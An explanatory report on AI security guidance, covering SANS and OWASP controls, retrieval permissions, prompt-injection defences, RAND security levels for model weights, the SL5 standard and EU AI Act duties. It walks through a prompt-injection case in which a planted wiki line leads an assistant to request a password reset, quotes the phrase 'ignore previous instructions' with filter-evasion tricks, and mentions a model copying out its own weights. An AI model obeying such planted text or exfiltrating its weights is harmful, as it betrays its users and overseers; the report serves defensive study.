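*Critical AI Security Guidelines, v1.1* (Abugharbia, Agrawal and colleagues) sorts its controls into six categories: access controls, data protection, deployment strategies, inference security (protecting a model while it runs), monitoring, and governance. In July 2025, the SANS Institute announced a joint set of controls with the OWASP AI Exchange, still planned around six domains (*SANS and OWASP Join Forces to Standardize AI Security Controls*, 2025). But *Critical AI Security Guidelines, v1.3* (Abugharbia, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) uses eight categories that match the Exchange's own.

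| Control | Category in version 1.1 | Category in version 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypting model files | Access controls | Conventional security controls |
| Protecting training data | Data protection | Conventional security controls |
| Keeping sensitive content out of prompts | Data protection | Data minimisation and obfuscation |
| Vetting public models | Deployment strategies | AI supply chain management |
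| Access rules outside the model | Deployment strategies | Limit model behaviour |
| Restricting an agent's tools | Inference security | Limit model behaviour |
| Filtering prompts and answers | Inference security | Model input and output handling |
| Rate limits | Inference security | Model input and output handling |

Monitoring and governance kept their names. The remaining category, data and model engineering, includes techniques such as training a model on examples of attacks.

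The most useful change in version 1.3 is that it splits up the inference security category, which mixed filters that have to detect an attack with limits that work even if the attack goes undetected. The new version mostly separates the two, except that it puts guardrails under limiting model behaviour, although its glossary describes them as filters on inputs and outputs.

The new categories also make it easier to divide the work. A security team can add the conventional controls to its existing programme and leave model engineering to the people who build models.

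Version 1.1 advised organisations not to share critical models, because attackers could experiment on a copy. In version 1.3, Abugharbia and colleagues add that attackers can often experiment on a similar public model anyway.

### Zero model trust

Version 1.3 also introduces "zero model trust", the principle that no AI model can be fully trusted, so every model needs controls and checks outside itself. The name echoes "zero trust" in network security, where a machine gets no special access just for being inside the company's network. A developer should treat a model's output much like text from a stranger. Abugharbia and colleagues conclude that a model should have no access to information it must never disclose, or to actions it must never take.

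Suppose the company also opens its support assistant to customers, and one internal document lists the largest discount staff may offer. (Version 1.1 has a similar example, in which employees may see more than customers.) The easy solution is to write in the system prompt that the assistant must not show internal documents to customers.

The search component then fetches the discount list whenever a customer asks about prices, so keeping the list private depends on the model. The customer might claim to be a manager or ask for a translation of everything the assistant has just read, and a single successful attempt is enough to expose the list. Abugharbia and colleagues call such controls inside the model "error prone" and often easy to subvert.

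### Document permissions at retrieval

SANS recommends applying access control lists, which record who may read each document, in the retrieval system. For the discount list, this could work as follows:

1. When the company adds a document to the search index, a program splits it into passages and stores the document's access list with each one.
2. The customer signs in. The application takes her identity from the login, never from what she types in the chat.
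3. The search component discards every passage that she may not read.
4. It ranks the remaining passages by how well they match her question and sends the best ones to the model.

Write A(p) for the people who may read passage p. For a user u with a question q, the search returns:

R(q, u) = the k passages most similar to q among those where u ∈ A(p)

The customer can now manipulate the model as much as she likes, but it can't reveal the discount list because it never received it.

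The order of steps 3 and 4 matters. If the search picked the five best passages before checking permissions, and four of them came from internal documents, the model would get only one passage, even if the sixth-best was public and answered the question.

OWASP AI Exchange warns that the database an AI assistant searches rarely enforces the same permissions as the system the documents came from. The program that builds the index usually needs to read every document, and unless it also copies the access lists, everyone who uses the assistant can effectively read them all.

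If the company withdraws a document from a group of employees, it also has to update the copied passages and delete any saved answers based on them. If the permission check fails, it is safer for the system to return no documents than to search without the check. A system that searches without it will keep answering questions, so nobody may notice the failure, and an attacker could cause it on purpose.

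Retrieval permissions can't protect anything the model memorised from the support records during fine-tuning, so the company should remove customers' personal details before training or use a different model for the public.

### One request from login to log

Permission checks at retrieval do little to stop an instruction planted in a document the user is allowed to read. To see which controls might stop it, suppose an employee asks the assistant why her laptop won't connect to the office network. An attacker has added a line to the wiki page on network problems, telling the assistant to open a ticket for a password reset on the finance director's account.

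The application first checks the employee's login. Abugharbia and colleagues advise against unauthenticated access to AI systems unless it is absolutely necessary. For outside users, the website must at least authenticate itself to the system behind it, so that nobody can bypass the site and send prompts directly to the model. These checks don't stop the planted instruction, because the employee is a legitimate user and the attacker never contacts the assistant.

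The rate limit also lets her single question through, because it is meant to slow attackers who need many attempts. According to OWASP AI Exchange's *Input threats*, an attack needing 10,000 queries takes about a week (167 hours) at one query a minute. With 50 accounts, the attacker would need only 200 minutes, so a company also needs a cap on total queries across all users.

Next, the input filter has to clean up the text before searching it for suspicious phrases. Otherwise, a filter looking for "ignore previous instructions" would miss the same words with invisible characters between the letters, or with a Cyrillic letter in place of the "o". A more flexible filter uses a second language model to check whether the text looks like an attack. OWASP AI Exchange recommends this for high-risk systems, but it adds delay and expense, and may require sending confidential prompts to another company.

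The employee's question is harmless, so the filter can catch the attack only if it also examines the wiki page. SANS therefore recommends filtering again after the application has added the retrieved text to the prompt. Even then, the planted line is hard to spot because IT support pages are full of legitimate instructions, such as how to reset a password.

Filters also raise false alarms. Suppose a hypothetical assistant handles 10,000 requests a day, ten of which contain an attack. A filter that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests would catch nine attacks and raise about 100 false alarms. Blocking every flagged request would frustrate the users who sent harmless ones, but making the filter less sensitive would let more attacks through.

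Before the model reads the page, the application marks where the retrieved text begins and ends and tells the model to treat everything between the marks as data. It should also alter any text in the page that imitates those marks, or the attacker could make it look as if the page has ended and a new instruction from the company follows. The marks make the model less likely to obey the planted line, but it can still ignore them.

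Suppose it does. It writes a correct answer about the network and also asks the ticket system for a password reset.

An output filter checks the answer before the employee sees it. *Security Assurance in the Age of Generative AI*, a Google paper by Grzelak, Olive and Pande, suggests using ordinary code that always gives the same result for the same text. Such code can check that an answer contains only safe formatting, and engineers can test it thoroughly without running the model. A second model can judge meaning better than such code, but the paper warns that an attack may pass through the first model's answer and work on the second model too. In this case the answer is good, so there is nothing for the output filter to block.

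The request to the ticket system then goes through a permission check. Because the employee only asked a question, the task's permissions don't include opening tickets, and the check blocks the password reset. The check doesn't have to detect the attack, which is a big advantage over the filters. If she had asked for a ticket, the check would also need a rule about the ticket's contents, for example that she can only request a reset of her own password.

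Finally, Abugharbia and colleagues recommend logging prompts, retrieved sources, outputs and tool calls. An investigator who sees the refused ticket can then trace it to the wiki page and delete the planted line. Without the retrieved sources, the investigator would see a harmless question followed by a strange request, with no obvious connection between them.

The OWASP AI Exchange advises investigators to be careful with a model's written reasoning, because it may not show how the model arrived at its action.

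### How reliable filters are

Developers often test a filter on a fixed list of known attacks, but a real attacker can see which wordings fail and try others. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that adaptive attacks of this kind defeated most of 12 published defences. The UK's NCSC has warned that it may never be possible to prevent prompt injection fully. OWASP AI Exchange says that, with current models, defences in the model alone can't solve the problem, and that success against fixed examples doesn't guarantee success against an attacker who adapts.

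This is strong evidence against relying on a filter to protect something valuable, but much weaker evidence against having one. Filters stop careless attackers and people who copy old attacks from the internet, and they make other attackers work harder. The company also learns from a blocked attempt that somebody is attacking.

A simple calculation shows how much that warning can be worth. Suppose a filter stops 99% of attempts and each attempt has the same chance of success. An attacker who makes n attempts gets at least one through with probability:

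1 − 0.99ⁿ

The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300, so the filter alone barely protects against a patient attacker. If the company suspends an account after five blocked attempts, the chance falls to about 5% per account.

The calculation understates the threat from an attacker who learns from each refusal, since his later attempts are better than his first. He might also practise on a copy of the filter if it is publicly available. When the attack uses planted text, there may be no account to suspend, but the attacker has more trouble learning which wordings the filter blocked.

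CoSAI's *Preparing Defenders of AI Systems* (2026) calls for "multiple independent barriers", but several language-model filters in a row are hardly independent. A permission check in ordinary code is more independent because it doesn't interpret the text.

### Limiting what a deceived model can do

OWASP AI Exchange recommends assuming that some prompt injection will succeed and limiting the harm it can do. One simple guideline is the Agentic Rule of Two. Without human supervision, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

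- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

The support assistant has all three, since it reads wiki pages that many people can edit, has access to confidential documents, and opens tickets. The company could remove the third by letting the assistant only draft tickets and having the employee submit them.

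The rule is easy to remember but doesn't cover every risk. An assistant that reads the wiki and opens tickets but has no access to confidential documents could still request a reset of the finance director's password. It would comply with the rule unless the company counted the ticket system as sensitive.

CaMeL is a more elaborate design. It converts the user's request into steps of code and attaches permissions to each piece of data. Suppose the employee asks the assistant to email a summary of the wiki page to her manager:

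1. A model that sees only her request writes a short program: fetch the page, summarise it, and send the summary to her manager.
2. A second model reads the page and writes the summary. It has no access to any tools.
3. The system labels the summary as coming from the wiki.
4. Before sending the email, ordinary code checks whether the company's policy allows text with that label to go to that recipient.

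The planted line can still distort the summary, but it can't add a step to the program or change who gets the email. The design works less well for tasks where the next step depends on what a document says, such as "follow the repair instructions on this page". Somebody also has to write the policies, and the final check achieves little if they are too loose.

Another option is to reduce an agent's permissions when it reads untrusted text. This works well for an agent that rarely reads such text. The support assistant reads the wiki for almost every question, so its permissions would almost always be reduced. The company might do better to decide which wiki pages it trusts and limit who can edit them.

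These designs all make the assistant less useful in some way. That is probably acceptable for a ticket system, where an employee can submit a draft with one click, but it matters more for an agent meant to work alone for hours.

### Turning the advice into requirements

The SANS guidelines are easy to read but hard to audit against, because much of the advice comes with no way to check whether an organisation has followed it. OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* is better suited to auditing. Version 1.0 has 191 requirements in 12 chapters, covering subjects such as input validation, output control and agent security. OWASP wants every requirement to be testable and leaves governance to other frameworks.

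Each requirement belongs to one of three levels. Level 1 is the baseline for every AI system, Level 2 is for systems that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions, and Level 3 is for critical infrastructure and other valuable targets. OWASP recommends at least Level 2 for most systems in live use. The support assistant would need Level 2 because of the confidential documents.

A testable requirement can still be weak. For example, under C9.4.3, the assessor verifies that an agent's credentials "rotate on a defined schedule". This is easy to check, but a company that replaced the credentials every ten years would pass.

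Another OWASP group focuses on generative AI. In September 2026, OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced a new list of the top ten risks for language-model applications and an Agent Control Standard for securing agents. The list is meant to raise awareness, and OWASP AI Exchange notes that it is intentionally incomplete, so it isn't suitable as a company's baseline.

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) focuses on who should do what. CoSAI launched in July 2024 and has more than 45 partner organisations, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to its *Addressing What's Next in Securing Enterprise AI*. Its risk map links the components of an AI system to their risks, the controls against those risks and the roles responsible for those controls. For example, it assigns adversarial training and testing to model providers and application developers. A company can therefore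 look up its role and ignore controls that only others can implement.

CoSAI describes seven roles, but its *Secure AI Tooling* names only two, the model creator and the model consumer. Google's *Risks*, part of the company's Secure AI Framework, uses the same two roles. Google donated that framework's data to CoSAI in September 2025, so the shorter list is probably left over from the original. The seven roles are more useful for a company that builds an application on someone else's model, because "model consumer" covers very different kinds of work.

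In April 2026, the non-profit Center for Internet Security (CIS) took a more conservative approach, releasing three companion guides that apply its existing security controls to language models, agents and the Model Context Protocol (CIS, 2026). A company that already uses the CIS Controls can extend them to AI without adopting a new framework. The *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Agents Companion Guide* (2026) focuses on the layer where an agent plans its work and calls tools, while the *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Companion Guide* covers identity, access, logging and application security.

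CIS wrote the guides with Astrix, which specialises in securing agents and their credentials, and Cequence, which specialises in securing applications and APIs. Their experience is useful, but both benefit commercially when companies treat those subjects as important.

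## Security levels for frontier model weights

Most guidance for practitioners covers protecting systems that companies have deployed. Developers of frontier models, the most capable of their time, must also guard against someone copying the weights. After a break-in, a company can change its passwords and restore a backup, but it can't recall stolen weights. The thief can run the model without the developer's filters, rate limits or logs, and can pass copies to others.

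According to RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, at least one frontier model, and arguably two, had already leaked irreversibly. The report cited leaks at Meta and Mistral. Weights are an attractive target because running a model costs far less than training it. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, but the report estimated that running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words).

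The thief may also be a state, which a general baseline isn't designed to stop. Companies often estimate their security by what an attack would cost, for example $500,000 for a way to break into a web browser. This underestimates the threat from states, because an intelligence agency that has already developed the attack can reuse it at little extra cost.

### Five levels for five kinds of attacker

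RAND defines five security levels (SL) by the attackers they should withstand.

| Level | Attackers | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication, encrypted weights |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Weights kept only on servers, outside penetration tests |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Few copies, narrow interfaces, an insider-threat programme |
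| SL4 | Leading state hackers in their standard operations | Hardware limits on outbound data, confidential computing |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Storage on a completely isolated network |

The definition of SL5 gives less assurance against the attackers at that level than the definitions of the first four levels give against theirs. A system at one of the first four levels can "likely" thwart its attackers, while SL5 requires only a plausible claim that the system would thwart most of its attackers.

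The report identifies 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories that range from exploiting software flaws to bribery and military takeover. Experts estimated how feasible each attack would be for each kind of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. A countermeasure generally belongs to the lowest security level at which the attack it addresses scores above 1. For example, if an attack scored 1 for criminal syndicates and 3 for standard state operations, the measure against it would first appear at SL4. Eight of the 38 attacks are probably feasible only for states, so a company that plans only for criminals could overlook them.

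The report's overview tables list about 160 measures: 26 at SL1, about 40 at each of the next three levels, and 17 at SL5. Each level also includes all the measures from the levels below it. The count for SL5 understates what that level requires, because one of its 17 measures calls for eight independent security layers, each of which should hold even if the other seven fail. SL3 requires two such layers and SL4 requires four.

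The levels are based on expert judgement, not measured rates of theft. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everybody, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND says the levels aren't a complete standard or a compliance regime, so a developer that claims SL3 is usually assessing itself.

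The levels may also need revising as attackers improve. Nevo warns in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI models will increasingly help attackers with few resources. If criminals can use AI to find software flaws that only states could find in 2024, some SL4 measures belong at SL3.

### Fewer copies and narrower access

At SL2, researchers may copy weights to other servers inside the company if every copy gets the same protection. SL3 allows only a few centrally managed copies, because one forgotten copy on a badly protected server can make the rest of the security irrelevant. Making another full copy requires approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security.

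At SL3, even authorised staff can't simply read the weights. RAND suggests three ways for them to work with a model:

- **Reviewed functions.** Researchers use only functions that the security team has checked. The team has to consider repeated use, because a function that returns a single weight looks harmless until a script calls it for every weight in turn.
- **Capped output.** Researchers can run any code they like on a secure server, but only a small amount of data can leave it.
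- **An isolated room.** Researchers have free access to the weights on machines with no outside connections, and nobody may carry electronic devices in or out.

The report proposes that at most 100 people have capped access, 50 have access to the isolated room, and 20 be able to copy the weights. Some of the experts wanted no more than a few dozen people to have any access, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. The interfaces would also disrupt existing work, because many popular tools for debugging and for interpretability research (the study of how a model works internally) need full access to the weights. Developers would have to adapt these tools or use them only in the isolated room.

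SL4 moves the limits into hardware, on the assumption that a state can get past almost any software. For example, a developer could use cables that can carry only a limited amount of data, and connect the weights to the outside only through simple chips that can't run arbitrary code.

### How much a cap on outbound data slows a thief

As in the earlier 140-gigabyte example, dividing the size of the weights by the cap gives the shortest time a theft can take. Suppose a frontier model has one trillion weights of two bytes each, or 2,000 gigabytes (GB). Copying them over an uncapped connection of 10 gigabits per second takes 27 minutes. RAND's example of an SL4 cap is 5% of the size of the weights per year, or 100 GB for this model, so the theft would take at least 20 years.

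However, the thief may not need all 2,000 GB. Models still work fairly well when each weight is rounded to four bits, which reduces this one to 500 GB. Many large models also consist of parts that specialise in different inputs, and according to the report, a quarter of the weights, or 125 GB at four bits each, might be enough to give a thief dangerous capabilities.

The last column of the table uses the report's example quotas for SL3, which let up to 50 researchers each take out 1 GB a month. The column assumes that the thief controls all 50 accounts.

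| What the thief copies | Size | No cap | 5% of the weights a year | 50 quotas of 1 GB a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 2,000 GB | 27 minutes | 20 years | 40 months |
| The four-bit version | 500 GB | 7 minutes | 5 years | 10 months |
| A quarter of the four-bit version | 125 GB | 100 seconds | 15 months | 2.5 months |

Fifteen months gives the developer a good chance of noticing, and the model might be out of date by the end. Two and a half months leaves much less time for either. The quotas total 600 GB a year, or 30% of this model, although the report elsewhere suggests a total of less than 1%. Split among 50 researchers, 1% would be about 33 MB each per month. A developer should therefore set the total first and then divide it among researchers. The report also advises assuming that the useful part of a model is no more than a tenth of the size of the whole.

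At SL5, up to 50 GB a month may leave the isolated network, which is as much as the 50 quotas allow. The protection comes mainly from other rules, which require several people to approve every transfer and limit the storage devices to holding at most a hundredth of the weights.

A cap also limits legitimate use. If an average answer is two kilobytes, 100 GB a year allows about 137,000 answers a day. That is plenty for a few hundred researchers, but a public chatbot with millions of users would need far more. The developer could run the model at many sites, each with its own cap, but would then have many more copies of the weights to guard. This may partly explain why some of the experts thought caps extremely useful and others thought they would severely harm legitimate use.

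*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the five levels to the techniques and know-how behind better models, which can leak in a conversation or a conference talk. It identifies 44 ways to steal such insights. Its main countermeasure is compartmentalisation, which means dividing up information so that few people know all of it.

### Two-person authorisation and insider threats

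An employee with the right permissions could weaken the cap by changing the program that enforces it. SL3 therefore requires at least two people to approve any change to sensitive code, and forbids a "force submit" option that skips the second approval. An attacker who has taken over two engineers' laptops could still propose a change and approve it overnight. SL4 adds a delay of at least 24 hours so other staff have time to see the change and block it.

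The SL3 insider-threat programme includes background checks for all employees and extensive screening every six months for those with access to the weights. It also trains staff to report suspicious behaviour. RAND cites a US Department of Defense report on employees convicted of taking data, which found that people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40% of cases. That is a decent argument for making reporting easy, but the figure covers only convicted employees, so it doesn't show how many innocent colleagues behave in ways that look just as worrying.

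A developer can also plant a fake copy of the weights that sets off an alarm if anyone opens it, though many experts believe such traps are ineffective. SL4 adds closer monitoring of everyone with direct access to the weights, comparable to the US programme for people who work with nuclear weapons.

### The SL5 standard

In 2024, RAND considered SL5 not yet achievable. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project founded in March 2025, wants frontier developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. Its participants include AI laboratories, chip providers, data centre operators and national security leaders, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

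The first draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) appeared in March 2026. It assumes an attack comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Its main use case is a laboratory close to automating AI research, because a state would have strong reasons to steal the laboratory's models or sabotage its work. Besides preventing theft of weights, the draft aims to protect research software and the model's inputs and outputs, and to prevent tampering and disruption. Each developer decides which of its models need this protection.

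Thiergart and colleagues wrote the standard as an overlay on SP 800-53 because high-security organisations already use that catalogue, and because an overlay shows only what SL5 adds or changes. The version updated on 4 June, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), lists 43 controls in ten families. The SL5 Task Force (2026) still labels it version 0.1.

The 43 controls aren't enough to reach SL5. This version covers only what a developer has to plan years ahead, and later ones will add most of the controls from existing high-security baselines. The early work is mainly on facilities, hardware and staff:

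- **Facilities.** Secure areas follow US government rules for rooms where people handle secret intelligence. They have shielding against radio signals, interlocking doors at every entrance and, wherever safety codes allow, no windows. It is much easier to build shielding into a new data centre than to add it to a working one.
- **Hardware.** An AI chip has to keep the weights secret even from the computer it is installed in. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still rely on that computer's main processor for part of this protection. New security features take chip makers years to develop, so developers have to ask for them while the makers are still designing the chips.
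- **Staff.** There are five sensitivity levels, with checks that range from basic screening to interviews with the employee and references. Only people at the highest level may enter secure areas without an escort, and at least two must be present at all times. Operations on the weights also need two people, at least one of them from that level.

The weights stay in "weight enclaves", isolated sections of a network that has no outside connections. All code must be tested and digitally signed before it runs in an enclave, so nobody can write and run code there interactively. Experiments designed by AI models run outside the enclaves, where the rules are looser.

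Each enclave must be in a single facility, with no direct network link to any other, and any data over the outbound limit must travel on encrypted physical media. This is a serious problem for developers who train one model at several sites, since the sites normally exchange large amounts of data. As a speculative solution, Thiergart and colleagues suggest carrying updates between sites once a day. They say training across sites may be infeasible under this rule.

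The draft overlay leaves some important values blank. It requires a hardware cap on data leaving an enclave but doesn't set a number. The underlying NIST control also calls for tests of whether data can get out, but the overlay doesn't specify how often, so one developer could test every week and another every two years.

The draft also lets a company's own chief security officer accredit its secure areas, but Thiergart and colleagues question whether this provides meaningful assurance. They also don't know whether private vetting can ever be good enough against a state, since a company can interview an applicant's references but doesn't have an intelligence agency's files.

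### What developers have promised

Several developers have frameworks that link a model's capabilities to the security it needs. In 2024, RAND said that these frameworks often named the attackers to guard against but had no concrete plans for security measures. The versions from 2025 were more specific:

- Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had put more than 100 security controls in place for Claude Opus 4, including two-person authorisation and limits on outbound data. It aimed them mainly at sophisticated attackers other than states, and didn't publish the size of the limits.
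- Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 recommended one of the RAND levels for each dangerous capability. The highest was SL4, for models that could fully automate AI research. A recommended level tells outsiders what the company is aiming for, but not which measures it already has.
- OpenAI's framework of April 2025 listed types of control for models with "High" capability, such as access management and independent audits. It didn't match them to a RAND level, so they are harder to compare with the other two.

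In all three cases, the company's own leadership decided whether its security was good enough. Outside audits can inform that decision, but customers and governments usually can't see the results. The companies can also revise these frameworks whenever they like, so anyone relying on a commitment should check that it is still in force. Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice have to state which attackers their security is meant to withstand.

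Secrecy is partly justified, because a full description of the defences would help attackers. But a developer could safely publish which attackers it plans for, which models it protects, and whether an outside team has tried to steal the weights.

### The cost to research

The main objection to SL5 is that it would cost too much and slow down research. A developer would have to pay for new buildings and hardware, and its researchers would have to wait for approval to run code they could previously run at once. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think protecting insights at the top two levels would restrict daily work even more, with limits on researchers' travel and communication. A careful developer could fall behind its competitors, and a thief might steal a similar model from one of them instead.

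Supporters of SL5 reply that the strictest rules need only apply to a small part of the work. For example, a developer could protect its weights at SL4 and its insights at SL2. Thiergart and colleagues also expect more of the most capable models' value to come from research inside the company and less from serving customers, so cutting such a model off from the internet would cost the developer less than it would today.

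They also argue that developers should start work on the buildings, chips and vetting for SL5 now and decide later whether to use it, because a developer that waits may find that it needs SL5 and can't achieve it for years. Nevo proposes a national effort to achieve SL5.

This argument is convincing for shielding in a new data centre, which is hard to add later, but weaker for rules that slow down daily work, which a developer can introduce when needed. Preparing early also costs money even if the developer never uses the result, and helps only if the developer recognises the danger at least six months in advance.

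The objection about competitors is harder to answer because no single developer can solve the problem it raises. If several developers have similar models, how easily a state can get one depends largely on the least secure developer, which is an argument for common requirements.

### Who should set and check the requirements

Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven US security regimes, in sectors such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They describe four options for AI developers and rate the security and the burden of each:

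| Approach | Who has to comply | Who checks | Security | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security standards in law | All developers of high-risk models | Government, with inspections and its own penetration tests | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers that want to sell to the government | A third-party assessor | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Developers that choose to join | A third-party auditor and an industry committee | Medium to low | Low |
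| Self-regulation with government help | Nobody | No formal check | Low | Low |

The ratings are judgements about regimes that don't exist yet, but the reasons for them are sensible. Strict conditions for federal sales could lead a developer to give up those sales. Similarly, an industry scheme needs members and may lower its requirements to attract them. But engineers who helped write the rules may follow them more willingly and know which would work in practice.

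Only the legal option would bind every US developer of high-risk models, which would solve much of the problem of less secure competitors. It would not cover developers in other countries, and Mitch and colleagues warn that overly strict rules could keep small firms out and harm US competitiveness. They think the choice should depend mainly on how dangerous frontier models are likely to become.

Industry certification could plausibly bring most developers to SL3, since companies can carry out the SL3 measures themselves. Reaching SL5 probably requires government help under any of the four options, because private companies can't match a state's vetting or its knowledge of other states' hackers. Under the fourth option, the government could give developers access to its vetting and penetration testing programmes. It could also do this alongside a law, to help developers meet the law's requirements.

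## Security requirements in EU and Chinese rules

The EU's AI Act requires developers to secure high-risk AI systems (Article 15) and the most capable general-purpose models (Article 55). China's main security standard for generative AI is formally voluntary, but it supports a filing process that many public chatbots have to go through.

### High-risk systems under Article 15

The Act classifies a system as high-risk based on what people use it for. One list covers uses such as recruitment, credit checks, education and law enforcement, and another covers products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. The CV-screening software in NIST's outline would be high-risk in the EU, while the company's support assistant probably wouldn't be, because answering questions about laptops isn't on either list.

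Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Developers must state the level of accuracy in the instructions for use. Robustness means coping with errors and faults, for example by having a backup. Cybersecurity means resisting outsiders who exploit weaknesses to change what the system does.

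The line between robustness and cybersecurity is unclear for machine-learning models. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that a model's output can change unexpectedly with or without an attacker. For example, hiring software has a robustness problem if it misreads CVs because applicants have started using a new layout, and a cybersecurity problem if an applicant hides white text in a CV to raise his score. The technical weakness may be much the same in both cases.

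Paragraph 5 names the weaknesses that developers have to address:

| Term in Article 15 | What it covers | Example in hiring software |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Manipulating the training data | Fake records of successful employees |
| Model poisoning | Manipulating pre-trained components | A downloaded model with a backdoor |
| Adversarial examples, or model evasion | Inputs designed to cause a mistake | Hidden text in a CV |
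| Confidentiality attacks | Not defined in the article | Extracting past applicants' details |
| Model flaws | Not defined in the article | A weakness that the developer failed to find in testing |

The list doesn't name prompt injection, but it does include inputs designed to cause a mistake, and a CV with a hidden instruction to recommend the applicant is clearly one. Theft of a model's weights would presumably count as a confidentiality attack.

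The developer needs measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each of these attacks. Covering more than prevention is sensible because prevention often fails. But the article requires the measures only "where appropriate" and sets no thresholds. It also requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness, but that provision does not mention cybersecurity.

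Article 15 doesn't apply yet because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems when it took effect on 27 July 2026. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

A system already on the market by then comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, although stricter rules apply to systems for public authorities. Hiring software first sold in November 2027 could therefore stay outside Article 15 for years. This gives developers a reason to release early and could discourage a major security redesign if it counts as a significant change.

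### Harmonised standards

To find out what "appropriate" means, developers would normally turn to a harmonised standard, a European standard that a standards body writes at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a system that meets it also meets the legal requirements it covers. Developers can still comply in another way, but they then have to show that their own measures meet those requirements.

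The standard for Article 15's cybersecurity requirements is probably not finished, because the comment period for the draft that DIN lists ended only in July 2026. The committee then has to address the comments and put a final text to a vote, and the Commission has to publish a reference to the standard.

EN 304 223, ETSI's baseline standard, doesn't appear to be harmonised under the AI Act. The Commission asked two other standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the harmonised standards, and ETSI says only that its own standard "supports" the Act. The developer of the hiring software could use EN 304 223 as evidence of good practice, but authorities would not have to presume that the software complied with Article 15.

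Late harmonised standards and delays in setting up national authorities were among the reasons for the postponement. Legal 500 warns companies not to plan on another extension, because the Omnibus sets fixed dates that don't depend on when the standards appear. If the cybersecurity standard is late again, developers will have to interpret Article 15 themselves.

### General-purpose models under Article 55

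Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". ASIS International, an association for security professionals, quotes the Commission's examples of such risks, which include making chemical or biological weapons easier to develop and losing control of the model. The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The company in the earlier example only lightly fine-tunes its model, so Article 55 is very unlikely to apply to it.

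Under the EU AI Act, developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and ensure adequate cybersecurity, according to the European Commission. The cybersecurity duty covers the physical infrastructure as well as the model. Open-source developers are exempt from some of the Act's duties for ordinary models, but not from these extra duties, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

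"Adequate" is no more precise than "appropriate", but the Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers more detailed guidance. Signing it is optional, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that developers may show compliance by other suitable methods.

Under the Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), a developer first sets a Security Goal, which specifies the attackers its security should withstand. These include non-state outsiders, insiders, and any other attackers the developer expects, given its models' current and likely future capabilities. The first two groups are close to the attackers in RAND's SL3. The goal includes state hackers only if the developer expects them. The Code leaves that judgement to the developer, but a developer of one of the world's best models could hardly claim not to expect them.

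The developer then chooses controls to meet the goal. The main groups are:

- **Networks and accounts.** Measures include multifactor authentication and regular patching.
- **Unreleased weights.** The developer keeps a register of every place where it stores them, encrypts them in storage and in transit, and uses confidential computing where appropriate.
- **Insiders.** People who could read or change the weights go through background checks. The Code also counts a model that copies out its own weights as an insider threat, and recommends sandboxes (isolated environments) to contain it.
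- **Checks on the security itself.** These include outside security reviews and tests in which a team plays the attacker.

ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) stresses that the right measures depend on the Security Goal. A developer may also replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. This flexibility is reasonable because laboratories have very different infrastructure, but it makes signatories' security hard for outsiders to compare.

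Under the commitment, protection of the weights can end when the developer publishes them, and a model is exempt if a more capable one is already free to download. A thief would gain little from stealing such a model. Customer data or unpublished research on the same servers would still be worth stealing, so the developer needs ordinary security there.

### The Commission's powers and first requests

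The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

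The European Commission's AI Office is responsible for checking the security of several of the world's largest AI developers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the office's enforcement powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. With a team that small, the office will depend heavily on what the companies tell it.

The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August, probably on 24 August. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, gives that date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which is less likely because it was a Saturday.

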